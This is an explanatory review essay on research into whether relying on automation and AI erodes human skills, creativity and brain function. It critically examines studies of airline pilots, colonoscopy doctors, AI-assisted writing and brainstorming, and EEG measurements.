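Some skills lasted better than others. People lost 1.15 SD on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 SD on physical ones. They lost 1.00 SD when researchers measured accuracy but only 0.32 SD when they measured speed. (The two differences overlap, because about two-thirds of the accuracy results came from cognitive tasks, compared with 14 of the 33 speed results.)

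A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who stop practising lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. For example, a trainee whose accuracy had risen from 50% to 80% would be back at 65% after about 6.5 months.

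All these people had stopped using the skill. People who work with automation seldom stop completely, since a pilot with an autopilot still flies and a doctor with AI still examines the patient.

### Pilots who lose track of the flight

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what 16 airline pilots could still do without automation. The pilots flew Boeing 747-400s and had almost 18,000 hours of flying time on average. All had trained thoroughly in flying by basic instruments and in navigating by radio beacons, but only two still practised basic instrument flying at least sometimes, and none practised radio beacon navigation.

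In a simulator, the pilots were rusty at flying by hand but still did it well. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows which control inputs to make, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses, 4 speeds and 1 altitude. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

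The 16 pilots did much worse without the computer that normally tracks the route. Only one got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more the point where they had to give up the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Fifteen could still tune the radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how to use it. The pilots made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next.

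Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots triggered the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

These results fit the finding that physical skills last better than cognitive ones. But nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, and the experiment included no pilots who had spent their careers in less automated planes. So some of the errors may be ones good pilots have always made, especially when every airspeed reading in the cockpit is wrong.

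Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, 20% of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and so were no longer practising. That is plausible, but a pilot who daydreams easily might also lose track of a manual flight without having lost any skill.

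### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) includes measurements from before the AI tool was introduced, which the pilot study lacked. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

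The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those done in the three months after, on days when the AI was off. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change, so there is no sign in this study that the doctors missed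 more of the most dangerous growths.

If AI caused the whole fall, about six in 100 patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the study included no centres that continued without AI over the same winter, and at least three other things could have lowered the detection rate.

The mix of patients may have changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The suspension let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and those people may have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the colonoscopy is missing from the records in 37% of cases, so the researchers couldn't fully adjust for such a change.

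The doctors were also busier in the second period. It includes 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with and without AI, which is 74% more than the first period, though the two were about equally long. Doctors in a hurry may search less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

The detection rate with AI is consistent with either deskilling or a change in patients or workload. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first. Such systems raised the rate by about 8 points on average in randomized trials, so with the same patients and workload, the doctors should have scored well above 28.4%. Deskilling could explain the shortfall if doctors searched less carefully even with the AI on. But a change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without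 AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

A third possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-off days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The same pattern appears among the doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should weaken women's skills more than men's, so the women may have had an unusually good autumn. But the most skilled doctors also have the most skill to lose, and regression to the mean doesn't easily explain the fall at all four centres.

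Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have shifted their attention instead of losing an ability. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who trust AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their reply to these and other critics, three of the Polish study's researchers wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

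### Norway and Japan

Two later studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

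| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors performed about the same throughout. The less experienced ones found more polyps with AI. They also appeared to do better afterwards, but only because the patients had changed. After adjustment for that change, their results were almost the same as at the start.

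Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A habit of waiting for the AI might fade once doctors stop using it for good. The experienced Norwegian doctors' last phase came about four months after the AI phase on average, so a brief dip might not appear in the figures.

The AI may also have affected the Norwegian doctors' skills less, because the experienced ones got no benefit from it and may have largely ignored it. The Norwegian study also used a different measure, which excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. AI helps most with these, so the study could have missed a decline in finding them.

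*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation closer to the Polish one. At one Japanese centre, half the rooms had AI and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. Over three years and 4,712 patients, their adenoma detection rate without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas seem to have got better. This is the strongest evidence against rapid deskilling, though gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss.

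The detection rate also may not measure the skill that matters most, since a patient with one tiny adenoma counts as much as a patient with three large ones. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. The team reports no evidence of deskilling but thinks the studies so far differ too much for a firm conclusion.

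The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that doctors lose skill, but it is a reason to run a proper trial. Researchers could randomly choose which centres get AI first, and test all the doctors without it before and after those centres start using it. Using the same recorded colonoscopies in every test would remove the differences between patients.

### Learning a job with AI

Workers also use AI for things they haven't learned yet. Contractor and Reyes mention four studies of this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, and the results are mixed.

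Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, scored substantially worse on a later test without AI. The library was new to them, so the lower scores show that they learned less, not that they lost existing skills. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found signs that customer-support agents learned from working with AI.

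Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. Cruces and colleagues (2026) found in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that adults with less education kept some of their gains on the immediate follow-up.

Experience may explain the difference between the lawyers. Suppose the AI drafts a patent claim (the sentence that defines what the invention covers) that is too narrow. A senior lawyer is likely to see the problem and fix it, which gives them practice in judging drafts, and perhaps pick up a useful phrase or idea from the rest of the draft. A junior lawyer may not notice the problem, and also misses the practice of writing the draft.

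The numerical model of the novice and the expert predicts the opposite, because it assumes that people learn only from work they do themselves. Someone who already understands a task may also learn from reading another solution to it. Beginners can learn from worked examples too, but an AI draft usually shows only the result.

Experience with the particular skill probably matters more than general experience. A developer may have written code for fifteen years and still be a beginner with a new library. Beginners can also benefit from these tools, as the support agents and the less educated adults did. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, the difference could reflect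 who they were or who taught them.

The order of events might also matter. The AI's mark works as feedback when a trainee has already searched the bowel wall and missed a growth, but if the mark appears first, the trainee has nothing left to search for. None of these studies tested that explanation.

### Particular skills and basic capacities

AI might also erode particular skills while sparing basic capacities such as working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it for a few seconds. A pilot who no longer keeps track of the next waypoint may still be able to remember a phone number long enough to dial it. Besides working memory, tracking a flight takes knowledge of the procedure and a habit of checking the chart, either of which could fade on its own.

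The evidence fits this view without proving it. The 747 pilots kept their hand-flying skills but struggled with navigation, which looks more like the loss of separate skills than a general decline. In the picture-copying study by Grinschgl and colleagues, offloading had no clear effect on short-term memory. But nobody tested the working memory of the pilots or the colonoscopy doctors, and basic capacities might decline too slowly for a study lasting a few months to detect.

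What an employer can do about a loss depends on whether the worker has lost a specific skill or a general mental ability. A lawyer whose drafting is rusty can go back to drafting, but if AI had weakened the lawyer's working memory, a drafting course would be much less likely to help.

### What refresher practice can restore

Researchers know more about when people need a refresher than about how much it restores. *Procedural skill retention and decay* suggests that where accuracy matters, people who wait more than six months for a refresher could lose half of what they gained from training. Casner and colleagues report that American aviation rules similarly bar pilots from flying by instruments alone after six months of inactivity.

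However, a rule based on inactivity wouldn't identify the problem in their study. The 16 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but a computer had done the navigation. Hours on the job are a poor measure of practice if a tool does the tasks that would keep a skill from fading.

The practice also has to resemble the real task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 SD when the later test conditions matched those of the training and 2.07 SD when they differed, although the second figure comes from only four results. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues think the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures. They recommend more practice in navigation and diagnosis, possibly on computer simulators. They also suggest that pilots could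 follow the automation more actively, but doubt that people can stay focused on a system that rarely goes wrong.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or do simulations with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Separate records would reveal a decline in unaided performance that results with AI could hide. Working without AI regularly may not be enough, though. In the second period of the Polish study, the doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it.

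One reason could be that doctors get little feedback on what they miss during ordinary work. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually has no way of knowing. Searching a recorded colonoscopy for growths and then seeing them marked might be better practice, because it would show the doctor each mistake.

Researchers don't yet know how quickly experts recover a skill that has become rusty. Bjork's theory of disuse predicts a fast recovery, because it holds that the skill is still there but harder to reach. The Norwegian doctors did as well after losing AI as before they got it, but they may have recovered quickly or never lost any skill. To find out, researchers would have to test people as soon as they lose the tool and again after a set amount of practice. The first test would have to be short, because people relearn a skill while being tested on it.

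## Generative AI and the diversity of creative work

Output diversity, or how much the works made by a group differ from one another, can fall even while each person's work improves. Suppose ten students ask the same chatbot for a plot, and it suggests to seven of them that a girl finds a mysterious letter in an attic. Each of the seven may write a better story than they would have alone, but anyone who reads all ten stories will find the same plot in seven of them. The students are unlikely to notice because none of them sees the others' stories.

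### Measuring how alike ideas are

To measure diversity, researchers usually have software turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers then calculate the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cosine similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ × ‖*B*‖)

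The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Averaging the cosines of all the pairs gives a score for the whole group.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses invented vectors with only two. Three people each suggest a use for a brick. The vectors for their suggestions, shown below, all have a length of 1, so the bottom of the fraction can be ignored.

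| Person | Idea | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Doorstop | (1, 0) |
| Ben | Bookend | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Chloe | Grind it up to make red paint | (0, 1) |

The similarity between the doorstop and the bookend is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The doorstop and the paint score 0, and the bookend and the paint score 0.6, so the group's average is 0.47. Suppose Chloe asks a chatbot and submits a paperweight instead, whose vector is (0.96, 0.28). The three similarities become 0.8, 0.96 and 0.94, and the average rises to 0.90. The group's ideas are much more alike, even if judges prefer the paperweight to the paint.

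A similarity score means little unless it is compared with other scores from the same task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pairs of essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.16 for pairs on different topics.

Findings about diversity also depend on whether researchers compare a person's ideas with each other or with other people's. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski compared ChatGPT with a deck of cards designed to prompt new ideas, in a study of 36 people. They report that each person's ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but that different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Someone looking only at their own ideas would therefore have had no reason to suspect this effect.

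### Short stories with AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people, who did not know which writers had been offered AI, rated how novel and how useful each story was. Usefulness meant how suitable the story was for its readers and for developing into a publishable book.

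| AI ideas available | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

(All figures are differences from the group without AI.)

Similarity rose by less than one point, but the scores of the stories written without AI covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the AI ideas moved the average story by about a tenth of that range. This is a modest change, too small to detect by reading two or three stories.

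The writers seem to have stayed close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than stories written without AI were. Letting writers request more ideas didn't clearly solve the problem, perhaps because all the ideas came from the same model.

The least creative writers gained the most. Before the task, everyone took a quick creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from each other as possible. High scorers gained almost nothing from access to five ideas, but low scorers' stories became 10.7% more novel and 11.5% more useful, which brought them up to the high scorers' level.

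Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off. Whether readers are worse off depends on whether they want better stories or more varied ones, and someone who reads fifty stories a week might care more about variety than someone who reads one.

### Brainstorming

Diversity matters more in brainstorming, because a company usually develops only a few of the ideas it collects. If ten employees propose ten versions of the same toy and the toy turns out to be unsafe, the company has no other idea to develop.

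Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran experiments in which people came up with ideas for things such as gifts or toys, using ChatGPT, a web search or neither. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues checked the analysis in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* (2025) and reported that ChatGPT raised the ideas' creativity ratings by between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the same data to see how much the ideas differed from one another.

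Across five experiments, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who worked without AI were all unique.

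Users were partly responsible for the drop in diversity. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that many of them typed similar prompts, and a model given the same request many times tends to return its most likely answers. One of the experiments showed no clear drop, and the researchers suspect that its task left so little room for variation that people's ideas would have been alike anyway.

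### How large the effect is

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies. People who used AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations (SD) more creative than that of people without it (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53), but their ideas were 0.86 SD less diverse (interval 0.40 to 1.33).

The second figure is much less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only six results in four studies and falls to 0.66 without the most extreme result. One of the four studies may not belong in this group. Its title describes a comparison of short stories by humans and by language models, and Holzner and colleagues also list it among their comparisons of people against AI alone, but not among those involving people who had AI help.

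That distinction matters because AI models writing alone produce much more uniform work than people who use them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human-written essay added two to eight times as much diversity to the collection as each GPT-4 essay. But people usually change what a chatbot gives them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that the AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other in meaning than the texts people submitted. The participants changed the wording more than the plot and style, so their stories were still more alike than those of people without AI.

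A newer meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), found a smaller effect. It pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same number of studies and results, reports an average increase in similarity of 0.33 SD. This is probably the better estimate, since it is based on ten times as many results. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker on open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paper clip.

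The effect also appeared when researchers compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, though Dolan (2026) notes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that few studies have done this. Fashions in essays and art also change for other reasons, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments.

Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Newer models could produce more varied work because they adapt better to each request. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier studies can't show whether output has become more varied, because each examined models at a single point in time.

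### Essays that stayed equally varied

Contractor and Reyes found no loss of diversity in the essays from their Middlebury experiment. They compared each essay with the others that had the same topic, prompt and access to AI. The average similarity was 0.788 without AI and 0.003 higher with it. For comparison, two essays on the same topic were about 0.07 more similar when they also answered the same prompt. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference was still close to zero.

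Some students had clearly used AI to write, since the share of text that a detector classified as machine-written was 22 percentage points higher in the AI group. But most AI users had asked only for explanations, and about 30% of the students who could use AI didn't, so the group average could hide some convergence among the few who had AI write for them.

Contractor and Reyes suggest that the essays in their study stayed varied because the prompts were open-ended, whereas people brainstorming tend to converge on the ideas AI suggests. This explanation fits the pattern that de Rooij and Biskjaer found, but the prompts weren't especially open. One prompt was to analyse the three main barriers to carbon capture, and it listed all three. The students also had the same introductory text, and their essays resembled it closely whether or not they used AI.

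A different explanation is that the prompt and the reading had already given everyone the same material. If thirty students must all discuss the cost of carbon capture, a chatbot that brings it up won't make their essays much more alike. The result is good evidence that AI doesn't always reduce diversity, but we can't infer much from it about tasks in which people have to find their own subject.

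### Keeping ideas varied

If people's work becomes more alike because they all get ideas from the same source, varying the source should help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment to test this. The researchers told an AI model to play ten different characters and had it write 300 story plots, which were diverse. People then wrote stories with or without access to the plots. The researchers concluded that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same AI in the same way, rather than from a limit of AI itself.

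*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of 6,875 essays, found that the same AI model could make essays either more alike or more varied in the depth of their arguments, depending on the prompt. On an index where positive numbers mean more alike and negative numbers mean more varied, argument depth scored +0.47 with a minimal prompt, +0.52 with one that delegated the work to the AI, and −0.89 with one that focused on structure. But argument depth was only one of six features in the analysis, and essays can differ in depth while making the same points.

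Meincke also recommends using several AI models, but they may be too similar for this to help. The Decoder describes a study in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Almost all the metaphors compared time to either a river or a weaver. According to Dolan, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett also found that answers from 22 chatbots were much more alike than those from 102 people. When they changed the chatbots' settings to make the text more random, the sentences stopped making sense. So a team that consults five chatbots may get the same idea from all of them, although neither study tested what people would do with the answers.

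The best-supported remedy may be to let people come up with the ideas. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories alone on one day and with AI on the next. The researchers randomly varied which parts of the work the AI did, then had GPT-4o sort the stories into genres.

| Who did the work | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.532 |
| People took part in ideas and outlining (first design) | 0.533 |
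| People took part in ideas and outlining (second design) | 0.527 |
| AI did the creative work and people confirmed it | about 0.59 |

The genres became more alike only when people did little more than approve the AI's work. Genre is a crude measure, since two detective stories can have nothing else in common, and plots could converge even if the mix of genres stayed the same. But the result fits Meincke's suggestion that a team should collect its own ideas before consulting AI, so that its members start from different ones.

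*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* found that AI users wrote more varied texts when the researchers rewarded originality. In the second of its two studies, the difference was significant on six of seven measures of variety in meaning. AI still made people's work more alike, whichever reward they got.

Mixing people and AI may even increase diversity over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through many rounds in networks made up of people, AI models or both. The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories but became less diverse. The mixed network started at about the same level as the human-only one, then gained the most diversity and ended up the most diverse. A one-off experiment like Doshi and Hauser's would not detect this change. These networks had a fixed mix of people and AI, though, and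 a workplace where everyone asks the same chatbot might behave more like the AI-only network.

There is still no general remedy for the loss of diversity in creative work made with AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier experiments covered only a few combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, so a remedy that works for short stories may not work for naming a product.

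### Creativity once the AI is gone

All these experiments measured work that people produced with AI or with its ideas available. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, with 1,100 people, that tested participants after taking the AI away.

In the first, 460 people thought of creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a pair of trousers, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone, another saw seven uses that GPT-4o had suggested, and a third saw seven strategies for thinking of uses, based on a well-known brainstorming checklist. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

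When working alone, people who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the control group, who had never had AI, in originality or in the variety of each person's ideas. People who had seen strategies produced less original ideas than the control group (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more alike (p = 0.017). They also kept producing ideas similar to one another's after the AI was gone.

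If AI weakens creativity by doing the creative work, it should have done the most harm to the people who saw finished ideas. They may have avoided this by largely ignoring the AI. For each object, they submitted nearly two fewer ideas than the AI had shown them, and their ideas averaged almost half a point lower than the AI's on a five-point originality scale. While the AI was available, their ideas were also no more similar to one another than the control group's were.

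The checklist may have harmed the other group by giving everyone the same way of thinking. Someone who has just spent six minutes asking what could be combined or replaced may keep doing so with the next object, even when another approach would work better. This effect could wear off within the hour, but a one-minute delay is too short to tell.

In the second experiment, 640 people did puzzles in which they had to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who saw GPT-4o's answers did best while they had them. People who received guidance instead of answers solved fewer puzzles than the control group when they later worked alone. These puzzles have one correct answer, so they test only a narrow part of creativity.

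In both experiments, guidance from GPT-4o did more harm than Kumar and colleagues had reason to expect, whereas the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial did no harm. One difference is that the tutor responded to what each student had written, while GPT-4o gave a list of strategies or related words that wasn't based on anyone's attempt.

### A week with ChatGPT and a test a month later

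Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the fraction experiments, followed people for longer in *When ChatGPT is gone*. Each day for a week, 61 university students did two creative tasks. They had three minutes to list unusual uses for an object, and they also designed new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 students had ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. All of them worked alone again on day 7, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge.

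The table shows the results for the first task. The figures for days 2 to 6 are averages.

| Day | Novelty, control | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all alone) | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 to 6 (one group with ChatGPT) | 21.9 | 39.7 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 (all alone) | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 (all alone) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

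(The students got different objects on different days, and the novelty scores for day 30 seem to use another scale, so only the two groups' scores on the same day are comparable.)

The ChatGPT group's large lead in novelty mostly disappeared on day 7, when the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.053). The students who had used ChatGPT were no less creative afterwards than those who hadn't, although Liu and colleagues write that long-term use "boxes human creative capability". In one of the paper's tables, the ChatGPT group is significantly ahead in novelty on day 30, but the text reports no difference. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a loss in creativity of half a standard deviation.

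The students' ideas did remain more alike. On day 30 the gap in similarity was 0.06, almost half the average gap while they had ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues report that chance would rarely produce such a gap (p ≤ 0.001), but they seem too confident. The pairs they compared are not independent, because one person with unusual ideas affects 29 of the 435 pairs in a group of 30, and the paper describes no adjustment for this.

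The doubling of the gap between day 7 and day 30 is also odd, since ChatGPT's influence should fade with time. By another of the researchers' measures, based on how widely the ideas were spread on a map of meanings, the two groups were equally varied on day 7. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that similarity lasts after people stop using AI, but they call this evidence preliminary because so few studies have tested it.

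Even if the similarity lasts, people may not have become less able to think of ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare the similarity to fixation, an older finding in psychology that seeing examples limits what people think of next. Students who spent five days reading ChatGPT's suggestions may have remembered the same kinds of answer, just as a class that studied the same ten poems might write similar poems a month later.

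A shared source of ideas is therefore a simple explanation for the loss of diversity in Doshi and Hauser's stories and in the brick-and-fan toys, and there is no evidence in those experiments of weaker ability. Only Kumar and colleagues found that groups that had received guidance did worse alone, and that deficit may not have lasted.

An experiment could distinguish the effect of remembering AI's examples from a loss of creative ability. For several weeks, some students would get ideas from the same AI source, while each of the others would get ideas from a different one. All the students would then work alone. If only those who had shared a source produced similar ideas, memory of the same examples would explain the similarity. If both groups had also become less original than students who never used AI, that would suggest their creative ability had weakened. Gupta and Shabista (2026) propose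 in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that long use of AI causes such "creative atrophy", but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

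## Whether disuse changes the brain

In medicine, atrophy means the wasting away of tissue, such as a calf muscle after six weeks in a cast. The claim that offloading causes a similar decline in the brain is much stronger than the claim that people do worse without a tool.

Disuse changes the brain in the trivial sense that any forgetting does. Skills depend on connections between brain cells, so a student who forgets how to divide fractions has presumably lost or weakened some of those connections. The claim that disuse causes atrophy is more interesting if it means that brain tissue shrinks, or that the loss is harder to reverse than ordinary rustiness.

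Lower brain activity while people use a tool shows only what the brain is doing at that moment. A structural difference between heavy and light users could mean that people whose brains were already less suited to the task rely on the tool more. Showing that brains shrink with tool use requires scanning the same people repeatedly over months or years. Most of the alarming claims about AI and the brain rely on studies of activity.

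### When someone else chooses the way

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, studied the hippocampus, the region that supports mental maps. They taught 24 people the streets of Soho, in London, and scanned their brains the next day while they watched ten films of routes through those streets. In five films, people had to choose a direction at each junction to reach a destination, and they chose correctly about 80% of the time. In the other five, the researchers told them which button to press, much as a phone tells a driver where to turn.

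The researchers counted how many other streets each street connects to. This number rises, for example, when someone turns out of an alley into a street with five side roads. When people were finding their own way, activity in the rear of the right hippocampus rose and fell with the change in this number as they entered each new street. The researchers found no such link when people were following instructions, and the difference between the two conditions was clear (p = 0.0001).

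The researchers tested whether activity in the hippocampus followed the street layout, not how active it was overall, so the result doesn't mean that the hippocampus switched off. It also can't be a sign of damage, because the same 24 people watched both kinds of film in the same session, and their hippocampal activity did follow the layout when they had to navigate.

In *When AI thinks for us, the brain gets quieter*, an article for IBM, Brodsky writes, without naming a study, that research from University College London has shown that overusing GPS can shrink the hippocampus. If Brodsky means the study by Javadi and colleagues, several of whom worked there, the claim is wrong, because nobody in that experiment used GPS and the results concern brain activity in a single session, not the size of any brain region.

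### Essays written with and without ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and the brain. In separate sessions, 54 people in the Boston area each wrote three short essays on questions from a college entrance exam, with 20 minutes per essay. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. While writing, they wore caps with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

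The researchers measured connectivity, or how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. They did this separately for several rhythms, from slow (delta) to fast (beta). The table shows how many links between electrodes were significantly stronger in one group than in the other.

| Rhythm | Stronger without tools | Stronger with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 78 | 31 |
| Theta | 65 | 29 |
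| Alpha | 79 | 42 |

(The paper also states that no theta link was stronger with ChatGPT, which contradicts its own count.)

Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that brain connectivity was strongest in people without tools, intermediate in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in a comment on their paper that the counts behind this comparison only show which group had the stronger connectivity on each link, so a group that leads on fewer links doesn't necessarily have weaker activity overall. They also found that a count for the beta rhythm favours the ChatGPT group, and that in some rhythms ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than people with a search engine.

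The number of comparisons is another problem. With 32 electrodes there are about a thousand links to test for each rhythm, so at the usual 5% threshold chance would produce about 50 differences. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not work out how or where. The totals in the table are about twice what chance would produce without correction, which is some evidence of a real difference. But neighbouring electrodes pick up similar signals, so one accidental difference between the groups could appear in many links.

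The groups were also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% chance would require about 100.

### What people remembered of their essays

After each session, the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group quoted one correctly.

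| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
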